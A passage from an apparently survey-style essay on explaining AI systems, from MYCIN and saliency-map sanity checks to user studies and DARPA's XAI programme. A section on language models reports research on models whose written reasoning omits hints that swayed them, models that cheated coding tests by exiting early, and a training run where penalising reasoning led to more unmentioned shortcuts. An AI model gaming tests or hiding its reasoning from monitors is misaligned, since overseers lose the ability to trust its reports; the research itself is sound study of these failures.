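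Some researchers now want to rebuild the explanation facility with language models. Paterakis and colleagues propose an AI agent that would take questions from managers, analysts or engineers, run the appropriate explanation methods and word the results for each of them. It would hold the kind of conversation that Moore and Paris wanted from an expert system in 1991. But EES could draw on a specification that recorded its developers' reasons, while the new agent would often have to work from charts like the lender's, in which averaging has already hidden the interaction.

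## Tests of whether explanations match what the system did

The lender's SHAP values hid an interaction, but they were correct as averages. An explanation can also be wrong about the model. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) describe a rejected loan applicant who reads that "employment stability" counted against them, when the model does not use that information.

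MYCIN's explanation facility could hardly misreport which rules the program had used, because the program recorded each rule as it applied it. The trace did not show why the rules should hold, but nobody needed an experiment to check that they had fired. REX's explanations lacked that guarantee of accuracy because REX built its own line of reasoning to the conclusion.

Post-hoc methods use one system to make a decision and another to explain it, so the explanation is not guaranteed to match what the first system did. Checking the explanation is difficult, because anyone who had a correct one to compare it with would not need the method. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, reports that researchers still debate whether a single true explanation exists. Garouani and colleagues add that there is no accepted way to measure whether LIME or the closely related xLIME is more useful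 for a given purpose.

Researchers have therefore had to test faithfulness indirectly. One test deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. A small loss casts doubt on the ranking. However, the retrained model is not the one the explanation described, and it may have found the same information in another input.

### Scrambling the network

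The best-known test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). If a saliency map shows which pixels a trained network relied on, then destroying what the network has learned should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until no learned weights were left, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. They tested a large network that classifies photographs and smaller ones that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing.

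The two methods that passed were the plain gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues proposed in 2013, and GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because they produced nearly the same map however much of the network was random. A developer using either to look for a fault in a network would have seen much the same picture whether or not the network had learned anything.

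Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

For methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values, randomizing the model's top layers reduced the correlation between the old and new maps to about zero, if the comparison considered whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. But a person could still make out the bird in the new map, because the original photograph showed through. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a simple program that outlines sharp changes in brightness, produces similar pictures without using any model. The experiment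 showed that how convincing a map looks is a poor basis for choosing a saliency method, though researchers had often chosen methods that way.

A map that passes the test depends on the network but may still highlight the wrong pixels. Failing is not conclusive either, because the result can depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights, so it passed. With an ordinary photograph of a single bird, the map may change little because the bird is both the most important object and the one with the most edges.

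Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier called HiT, whose saliency maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised.

### Six explanations of one prediction

Another way to test explanations without knowing the right answer is to compare several of them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used post-hoc methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial according to one method and against it according to another.

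Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models trained on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they listed the 11 words each method ranked most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the words held the same position in both lists. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored large image patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

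Disagreement between two explanation methods does not prove that either is wrong. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants using only two factors, giving 2 points for each year in their current job and 5 points for each loan they have repaid. One applicant has been in their job for ten years and has repaid one loan.

| | Years in job | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's value | 10 | 1 |
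| Gradient (points for each extra unit) | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient × input (points received) | 20 | 5 |

In a model that anyone can read, repaid loans matter more when measured by the gradient, while years in the job matter more when the gradient is multiplied by the input. Both results are exactly right because the two methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues found that these methods consistently disagreed on a set of criminal justice data, including for simple models.

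The practical risk is that users may not know which question a method answers. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) examines the same problem in programs that summarise text, and tries to reduce the conflict by explaining the text in segments.

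*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different methods explain it in the same way. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both mislead. Post-hoc explanation usually takes the model as given, whereas here the developer changes the model to suit the explanation methods.

### Correct explanations that reveal very little

Even a faithful explanation may be almost useless for predicting what the model will do next. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, work out when this happens. Suppose an auditor knows that a lender's formula *f* belongs to some class of functions *F*, and learns its prediction for one applicant, *x*₀. The auditor can discard every function in the class that gives a different prediction. Call the remaining set *F*<sub>predict</sub>.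 The lender then supplies an explanation, and the auditor also discards every function that would have received a different explanation, which leaves *F*<sub>explain</sub>. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if

$$\text{Rad}(F_{\text{explain}}) < \text{Rad}(F_{\text{predict}})$$

where Rad is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. An informative explanation leaves the auditor with a less flexible set of possibilities.

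If the auditor knows only that the formula is smooth, its gradient at *x*₀ is not informative. The gradient rules out formulas with a different slope at that point, but a smooth formula can bend sharply right beside it, so the output for the next applicant could be almost anything. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP when the model is a decision tree of any size. SHAP becomes informative if the tree is shallow, and gradients become informative if the formula has limited slopes and curves. A developer can also help by guaranteeing that an explanation holds for similar cases too.

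Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for every case must already be simple. Their proofs support this for several popular methods, though their definition of "informative" is strict. Martens and colleagues describe an applicant who learns that earning $200 more would have secured the loan. The applicant would surely find that useful, but it describes one other point, so it doesn't count as informative under Günther and colleagues' definition if the auditor knows only that the formula is smooth.

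A developer may also be able to show that a trained network, unlike some smooth functions, changes slowly from one case to the next. Explanations of the network would then reveal more about it. But showing this requires studying the model as well as its explanations.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In a 2019 journal article, Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin's argument starts from the claim that a post-hoc explanation must misrepresent the model somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with a model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and a judge or doctor deciding about one person cannot tell whether that person's case is one of them. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which cannot differ from what the model computes.

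Rudin's main example is a dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to account for them even after controlling for age and criminal history. It accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica mistook a property of its own linear model for a property of COMPAS. Outsiders could easily settle the question if they could read the COMPAS model.

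Some explanations are accurate but leave out the reason for a prediction. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two nearly identical saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps may correctly show which parts of the image the network used, but not why it would label the dog a husky rather than a flute. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

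Faithfulness is only one argument for interpretable models. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the 130 or more entries on each COMPAS form, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 2 per cent for a rule list that needs only age and number of past crimes. Readable models can also help developers improve their data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, performance varied by at most 1 per cent between algorithms on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance much more, and the most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful inputs.

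The argument for interpretable models depends on two claims that are true in some cases but not others. The first is that an interpretable model can do the job about as well as an opaque one, which is often true for tables of meaningful data but not for language. The second is that users cannot tell when an explanation is wrong.

### Partial explanations that people can check

The best reply to Rudin is that people can test many of the claims in an explanation, even when they cannot follow the whole model. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their income had been 21,000. Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering 21,000. If the model approves the loan, the claim is true, even if the explanation is incomplete.

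The same check works on Rudin's surrogate that attributes a prediction of re-arrest to race. The surrogate and the original model make the same prediction about the defendant, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error. But the original model has no input for race, so changing the defendant's race cannot change its prediction, and the explanation fails the check. An explanation can therefore be incomplete and still contain claims that are correct and easy to verify. The weakness of this reply is that applicants and defendants rarely have access to the model and must rely on someone else to run the check.

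*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that doctors' own explanations often differ from the mental processes behind their judgments, and that other people rely on these explanations anyway. It also cites an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they could see saliency maps. That is good evidence that the maps were useful, but not that they showed what the model had used, because a map that drew attention to a suspicious part of an X-ray might help a radiologist even if the model had used something else.

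Oh makes a similar case for science. A biologist can treat an imperfect explanation of a model as a hypothesis and test it in the laboratory. This works well when someone is going to run the experiment. No such test protects a prisoner who is refused parole because of a faulty explanation, so Rudin's argument is much stronger there.

### Language models that explain themselves

Nobody can yet replace a large language model with an interpretable one, but a user can ask it why it gave an answer and get a fluent explanation. This looks like MYCIN's WHY command, except that MYCIN looked up the rule it was using, while a language model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text. Nothing in that process requires the explanation to match the computation that produced the answer.

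In Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers traced the features Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another determined from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ended in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

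The model probably described the schoolbook method because its training text contains many people explaining addition that way, whereas it had to develop its own way of calculating. The schoolbook method justifies the answer, since anyone who follows it will also get 95, but it does not describe what the model did. The researchers' account is also approximate, but they based it on the model's internal activity, which the written reply showed no sign of reflecting.

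Reasoning models might be expected to do better, because they write out their reasoning before they answer and use that text as they continue. Unlike an explanation written afterward, this reasoning can affect the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of whether the written reasoning is complete. The researchers added hints about the answers to questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare with the model's, but in this test they knew one thing that had influenced the answer.

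According to 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), a Japanese explainer on this research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning was on average about 1.4 times as long when it left out the hint as when it mentioned it. In the cases where it left out the hint, it often worked through the options one by one as if it had reached the answer that way.

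These figures cover only questions where a hint changed the answer, and they measure whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, so they do not show that three quarters of Claude's reasoning was false. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test without planted hints, in which models answer "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate was as high as 13 per cent for one model, but only 0.37 per cent for R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. The same Claude model did badly on the hint test but almost perfectly on this one. This test detects only reasoning that leads to a contradiction, so it would miss a hidden influence that pushed both answers towards the same conclusion.

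Another test alters the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes, much as Adebayo and colleagues altered the network to see whether the map changed. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of 13 models as they solved mathematics problems. Arithmetic errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50 to 60 per cent, so those models were clearly using the text. Superfluous steps reduced it by at most 6 per cent. Larger models lost much less accuracy from the arithmetic errors. They may have noticed and corrected the errors, or their answers may have depended less on what they had written. The study was about robustness, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

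The Japanese explainer also describes a 2025 OpenAI study of models that cheated on programming tasks by exiting a test early so that it appeared to pass. A monitor given only the models' actions caught 60 per cent of the cheating, while one also given their reasoning caught 95 per cent. This fits the argument that partial explanations can still be useful, since a reader can investigate a suspicious passage without assuming that the rest is complete.

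### How training can make written reasoning less faithful

The usefulness of written reasoning depends on how developers train the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (getting credit for a task without properly doing it) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

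If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The penalty made the reasoning look better but did not improve the model's behaviour. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The result comes from a single small run, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

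Training shapes a language model's stated reasoning, so it can change the model's account of what it did without changing its behaviour. MYCIN's explanations did not have this weakness. Its developers could reword the English translation of a rule, but the trace would still record whether the rule had fired.

In the 1980s, producing a good explanation in English took a lot of work. Swartout had to supply XPLAIN with facts and principles before it could explain why potassium mattered. A language model can now easily write a similar paragraph about almost anything, so a clear and sensible explanation is no longer much evidence of how the system reached its answer. Getting that evidence usually requires access to the model, to change its inputs, randomise its weights or switch off some of its features. This is a reason to study the model itself even where it can't be replaced with a readable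 one, as Rudin proposes.

Research on a model's internals needs the same scrutiny, because the label "Texas" on a feature is also an explanation that may be wrong. Anthropic's researchers tested that label by swapping in the California features.

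## Experiments with users of explanations and interpretable models

In experiments with expert systems, users mostly liked explanations and sometimes made better decisions with them. No result was bad enough to explain why researchers lost interest in explanation facilities. The results for learned models are less encouraging. Explanations add very little to people's accuracy when they already have an AI system's prediction, and in one large set of experiments, people who could see how a model worked were worse at correcting a serious mistake it made.

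### What physicians asked for

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about computer systems that give clinical advice. Eighty-five had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 answered a questionnaire mailed to 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians. The physicians rated 15 possible capabilities of such systems from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

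| Capability | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

In Teach and Shortliffe's survey, physicians rated explanation first, well ahead of perfect accuracy. The 29 researchers and other non-physicians on the course rated it even higher, at 1.78. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The survey supports that prediction less strongly than it supports the ranking, because the physicians were rating descriptions of systems and 46 per cent of them had no experience with computers. Nobody observed whether they would open an explanation or act on it.

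In *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians with intensive care experience* (2026), 87 per cent of the physicians surveyed agreed that the treating physician must always be able to understand an AI system's results.

Clinicians were less enthusiastic about explanations when researchers gave them some to use. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), doctors who prescribed for sepsis with AI advice rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Those who found them more useful were no more likely to follow the AI's suggestions. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) reports that adding explanations to a recommendation did not significantly change clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding.

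### Trace, justification and strategy

By the 1990s, some researchers had noticed how little evidence there was that explanation facilities worked. According to *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, people had assumed since MYCIN that knowledge-based systems needed to provide explanations, but had no theory of why users would want them.

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) tested three types of explanation on 20 practising auditors, who evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system in a laboratory. The types were traces, justifications and descriptions of a system's overall plan, called strategy explanations.

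Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This supports Clancey's and Swartout's view that a trace leaves out something users want. But the experiment measured acceptance, which is desirable only if the advice is good. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in fields like auditing, where decisions are important and hard for users to check. A persuasive explanation of bad advice could do the most damage in those fields.

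Nunes and Jannach list two studies that compared these three types of explanation. In one, probably Ye and Johnson's, justifications were the most persuasive. In the other, traces were the most useful and the most effective at helping people judge the advice, though users were no more satisfied with them. If both results are right, the most persuasive type of explanation may not be the one that best helps people decide. Two studies are too few to establish this, but they show that it is too simple to say users prefer justifications.

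### When people consult explanations

An explanation facility can also fail because people don't use it. In *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001), Shirley Gregor studied 41 people using a working system for personal financial planning. They consulted explanations more often when the task required them to work with the system on the solution. The difference was larger among people who had explored the explanations more fully during an earlier, guided stage.

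People who read explanations more often also solved the problems better. The explanations may have helped them, or more capable and careful people may have read explanations more often. The experiment varied the kind of problem but not how many explanations people were assigned to read, so it cannot separate these possibilities.

*Explanations from intelligent systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) reviewed earlier experiments, mostly with knowledge-based systems, and identified three occasions when explanations matter to users: when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, and when they need a particular piece of knowledge to do their part of the task. Even then, people tend not to use explanations that take too much effort to get. Gregor and Benbasat recommend making explanations specific to the case and either displaying them automatically, if this is unobtrusive, or putting them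 behind a link.

To get an explanation, MYCIN's users had to type WHY or HOW and then work through the rules. A low number of requests therefore does not show whether they would have found the explanations helpful.

### What the reviewed user studies found

Nunes and Jannach's review also summarises user studies of other advice-giving systems, including many recommender systems. The studies had a median of 54 participants, ranging from 7 to 556. The median was 98 in studies that compared separate groups and 40 in those where each person tried every version. Small studies can easily miss a modest effect, so a typical finding of "no difference" does not show that explanations had no effect.

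Users mostly found a system more transparent, trusted it more and were more satisfied with it when it gave explanations than when it gave none. The other results showed no effect. But Nunes and Jannach point out that users can feel they understand a system even when its explanations do not match how it works.

Results on effectiveness conflicted. Researchers usually measured it by how far users over- or underestimated an item, such as a film, when they judged it from the explanation. Some of the conflict seems to come from differences in the quality of the advice. In a study with a robot, explanations improved people's decisions when the robot had low ability but not when it had high ability. Ehrlich and colleagues found that explanations helped when the system offered a correct recommendation, but not when it had none to offer.

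In four studies by Tintarev and Masthoff, people tended to be more satisfied with explanations that emphasised features they personally cared about. But in one of the four, these explanations were significantly less effective than less personal ones at helping people choose.

Explanations slowed people down in two of the three studies that compared decision speed with and without them, because people had more to read. In the third study, people decided faster with explanations. Taking longer is not necessarily bad if people use the time to reach a better decision.

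Nunes and Jannach recorded the conclusions researchers drew from their own studies without questioning them. They also recorded only whether an effect was positive, negative or neutral, so a tiny benefit counted the same as a large one. Their summary is good evidence that explanations generally did not put users off, but it cannot show how much they helped.

### Showing people how a model works

If interpretable models serve end users better, people who can see inside a model should make better use of its predictions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with the help of a linear model.

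In the first experiment, some participants saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights as well as its predictions, and the rest saw only the predictions. This made four groups, and a fifth had no model. With one exception near the end, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions were the same, so nearly any difference in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

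After practising on ten apartments, participants worked through twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The twelfth apartment was fictional, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high.

Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense it was more interpretable. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other participants followed the eight-input model with hidden weights. On average, they would have done better to accept the model's predictions without adjusting them.

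On the twelfth apartment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not, even though they could see the $350,000 figure. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high produced almost the same results.

The third experiment asked people for their own estimates before they saw the model. This let the researchers calculate how far each person moved towards its prediction. If *u*₁ is the first estimate, *m* the model's prediction and *u*₂ the final estimate, then

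$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so its weight is 0.5. Showing people a simple model in full made no meaningful difference to this figure. However, people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already thought about the apartment.

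In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out that certain apartments had unusual layouts. People who saw the weights were again less likely to correct the mistake when there was no note, but the difference nearly disappeared when there was one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights had overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice the strange layout. Participants who saw all eight weights did particularly badly in the first two experiments, which fits this explanation, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

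These results count against the assumption that people will use a model better if they can see how it works. They are weaker evidence on whether organisations should build readable models, because the "black box" was the same kind of simple model with its weights hidden, and the participants were members of the public who saw each apartment briefly. Physicians who have time to study a readable model may well spot a misleading pattern like the one for asthma in the pneumonia data. Once a developer has corrected that pattern, later users benefit even if they never see how the model works.

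### How much explanations add to AI advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people chose between options, and researchers could score their decisions as correct or incorrect. Each study compared people given an AI prediction and an explanation with people given only the prediction or no help.

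Haag measured the differences in standard deviations, which reflect how much people's scores vary. People performed 0.52 standard deviations better with predictions and explanations than with no help (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 better than with predictions alone (0.01 to 0.16). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the predictions. If scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, adding explanations to predictions would produce about nine more correct answers per thousand decisions.

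Even the small benefit of explanations may be an overestimate, because it was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. It was 0.05 and not statistically significant in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns about bias, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, and the interval included zero.

The effect on performance did not differ significantly between types of explanation. The estimated effect was 0.11 for feature attributions such as LIME and SHAP, 0.07 for explanations that showed similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe a change that would alter the prediction. Haag suggests that a type of explanation may suit one task and not another. For example, someone planning how to qualify for a loan could use a counterfactual, while someone who only has to sort applications quickly may have no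 time for it.

Haag excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output, the task on which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the clearest benefit of a simple, visible model. The analysis also did not cover learning, confidence or decision time. Because most of the included studies used post-hoc explanations, Haag could not test whether interpretable models do better than such explanations, and suggests that comparison for future research.

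### Claiming interpretability without testing users

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** tests people on the real task. If a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers should see whether doctors diagnose them better with it. They should also compare its explanations with ones written by people.
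- **Human-grounded evaluation** tests people on a simplified task, often with members of the public. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or work out what would have to change to produce a different output.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. Researchers use a formal measure as a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of inputs or the depth of a decision tree.

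The apartment experiments were human-grounded. Craven and Shavlik's use of tree size to measure comprehensibility was functionally grounded.

Proxy measures are inexpensive and make it easy to compare algorithms. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the measure tracks what users can do. They also accept proxies when a method is at an early stage or when experiments on people would be unethical. They write that a researcher may declare rule lists interpretable and then look for a better algorithm to produce them. The researcher can then report "improved interpretability" after showing only that the list is shorter.

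The apartment experiments show why validating a measure for one purpose is not enough. People could predict a visible model more easily when it used fewer inputs, so a developer who wants predictability has some reason to count inputs. But the experiments give no reason to expect that fewer inputs will help people catch a model's mistakes.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that researchers who study language models rarely test explanations on real tasks, because such tests take a long time and apply to only one use. The survey uses "functionally-grounded" to mean how well an explanation reflects the model, a definition that covers Adebayo and colleagues' test of saliency maps. Such a test can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but not whether a faithful one helps a reader.

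Researchers seem to be paying more attention to users. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles on user studies and describes growing interest in such studies after an early period when people had little part in evaluating explanations.

### Are developers the right users?

Miller and colleagues think researchers neglect users because they build explanations for themselves. They borrow the argument from Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers designing for people like themselves. The experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge which explanations will make sense to someone who doesn't understand it.

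Miller and colleagues draw on psychology to show what such experts might miss about how people ask for explanations. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, and they expect one or two causes rather than a complete list. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know how they differ from someone the lender approved, which may be hard to find in a chart that scores thirty inputs.

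The same research shows that people tend to prefer simple explanations even when a more complicated one is more likely to be true, and that truth is not the most important thing they consider when they judge an explanation. A developer who kept whichever explanation users rated highest could easily end up with one that misdescribes the model, so user studies cannot replace tests of faithfulness.

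One reply to Miller and colleagues is that developers are users too. MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging tool, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that a data scientist looking for a fault may need something different from a manager or a regulator. LIME is useful if it helps an engineer discover that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, even if a member of the public could not understand its output.

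That reply justifies building explanations for developers, but it doesn't show that they work. Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners mostly had no sound way to choose between conflicting explanations. None of the user studies in Nunes and Jannach's review focused on debugging, partly because the review excluded explanations meant for data scientists.

Miller and colleagues accept proxies as a valid way to evaluate explanations, especially early on, and do not insist that every paper include an experiment with people, so the dispute is narrower than their complaint suggests. A paper about a debugging tool should show that the tool helps developers find bugs, and a paper that promises to help patients or borrowers needs evidence about them.

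### Why user experiments do not explain the shift

The experiments support the criticism that an expert system's bare trace often gives users less than they want. Swartout responded to that complaint from his users by building a better explanation facility. Ye and Johnson's result also supports this approach. If auditors respond best to justifications, the obvious remedy is to supply them, which a short list of learned rules does not do.

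This line of research continued after expert systems declined. In *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, Wang and Benbasat (2007) tested how three types of explanation affected shoppers' trust in online recommendation systems. They still called the part of the system that produced the explanations an explanation facility.

Explanation facilities may still have disappointed people at work. If users seldom opened them, the companies that paid for them could have noticed and stopped paying. Gregor and Benbasat's findings about effort make this plausible, but testing it would require records of how often people consulted explanations in their daily work, which these experiments did not collect.

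Evidence from users cannot have done much to attract researchers to interpretable models either. In 2018, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wrote that relatively few experiments had tested whether such models achieved their intended effects. By then, researchers had been developing decision trees and additive models for more than thirty years. They must have had other reasons, such as being able to check the models themselves.

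## What funders, laws and companies asked for

DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for explanations aimed at users in the 1980s and again from 2017, when it also paid for interpretable models. European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions but does not require the model behind them to be interpretable. Neither case shows institutions dropping explanation facilities in favour of interpretable models. Such a change could have accounted for a shift that experiments with users do not explain, because researchers respond to funding and law as well as to evidence.

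### DARPA's two programmes

Swartout, Paris and Moore (1991) write in *Explanations in knowledge systems* that they developed Explainable Expert Systems under DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, a large AI research programme that began in 1983. DARPA was therefore willing to fund a project that treated explanation as part of a system's design. The researchers may have proposed the idea themselves, so the grant does not show that DARPA had asked for explanations.

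In August 2016, DARPA issued *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a call for proposals for machine learning techniques that "produce explainable models" and for ways of explaining those models to end users. One intended user was an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a program has recommended investigating some activity further.

According to DARPA's short history of the problem, early AI systems could produce a trace of their reasoning, and researchers had done a lot of work on turning traces into explanations. But the systems cost too much to build and coped badly with the real world, and the learned models that succeeded them were more effective and more opaque. On this account, the old explanations fell out of use because the systems did. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), add that the explanations were also inadequate because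 summarising a system's inner workings does not explain enough, much the same complaint that Swartout and Clancey had made. Both accounts come from people presenting a new programme decades later, so they are better evidence of what DARPA wanted in 2016 than of why designers changed course in the 1980s.

The call suggested three ways to make models more explainable:

- **Deep explanation:** change a deep network so that it learns features people can understand, or train a second network to generate explanations.
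- **Interpretable models:** use algorithms that learn more readable structures, such as rule lists.
- **Model induction:** experiment on any model as a black box and infer an approximate model that people can understand, as LIME does.

Rule lists are intrinsically interpretable and model induction is a form of post-hoc explanation, while deep explanation could be either. Under deep explanation, DARPA listed "explanation generation facilities" among the things a network might learn, a phrase very close to the vocabulary of expert systems.

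DARPA wanted each team working on models to build an explanation interface too, with a dialogue that would let users ask for more detail. It wanted the model and the interface designed together, and cited Swartout, Paris and Moore's article among the earlier work. When bidders asked which of the two counted for more, DARPA replied that they were "weighted equally" (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions*, 2016). It would even fund a team that concentrated on explanation interfaces for existing machine learning methods.

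Some of DARPA's other answers departed from 1980s practice. The agency accepted that systems might need some background knowledge, but wanted to avoid "a manually intensive knowledge engineering effort" of the kind Explainable Expert Systems had depended on. Teams also did not have to tailor explanations to what each user knew. The user would be an expert in the subject but not in AI, and the explanation had to give an understandable reason for the decision but did not have to persuade anyone.

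DARPA expected to fund about eight to twelve teams to build models and interfaces, at $800,000 to $2 million per team each year, or $6.4 million to $24 million a year in total. Another team would study the psychology of explanation.

### What the XAI programme produced

Eleven teams began work on models and interfaces in May 2017, and the programme ended in 2021. The psychology team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, had a direct link to expert systems through Clancey, who had found the gaps in MYCIN's explanations. He describes his part in the programme in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

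The teams' designs often kept the explanation separate from the model. Gunning and Aha describe one by the company Charles River Analytics and its partners. The software searches a trained network for concepts that a user would recognise, then adds or removes each concept and records how the network's output changes. It uses the results to build a model of causes and effects, which it presents to the user as a narrative. REX also told users a story, but the Charles River software measures the links in its story on the network itself, which REX did not do for the system it explained. This gives more reason to think the Charles River explanations are faithful to the network.

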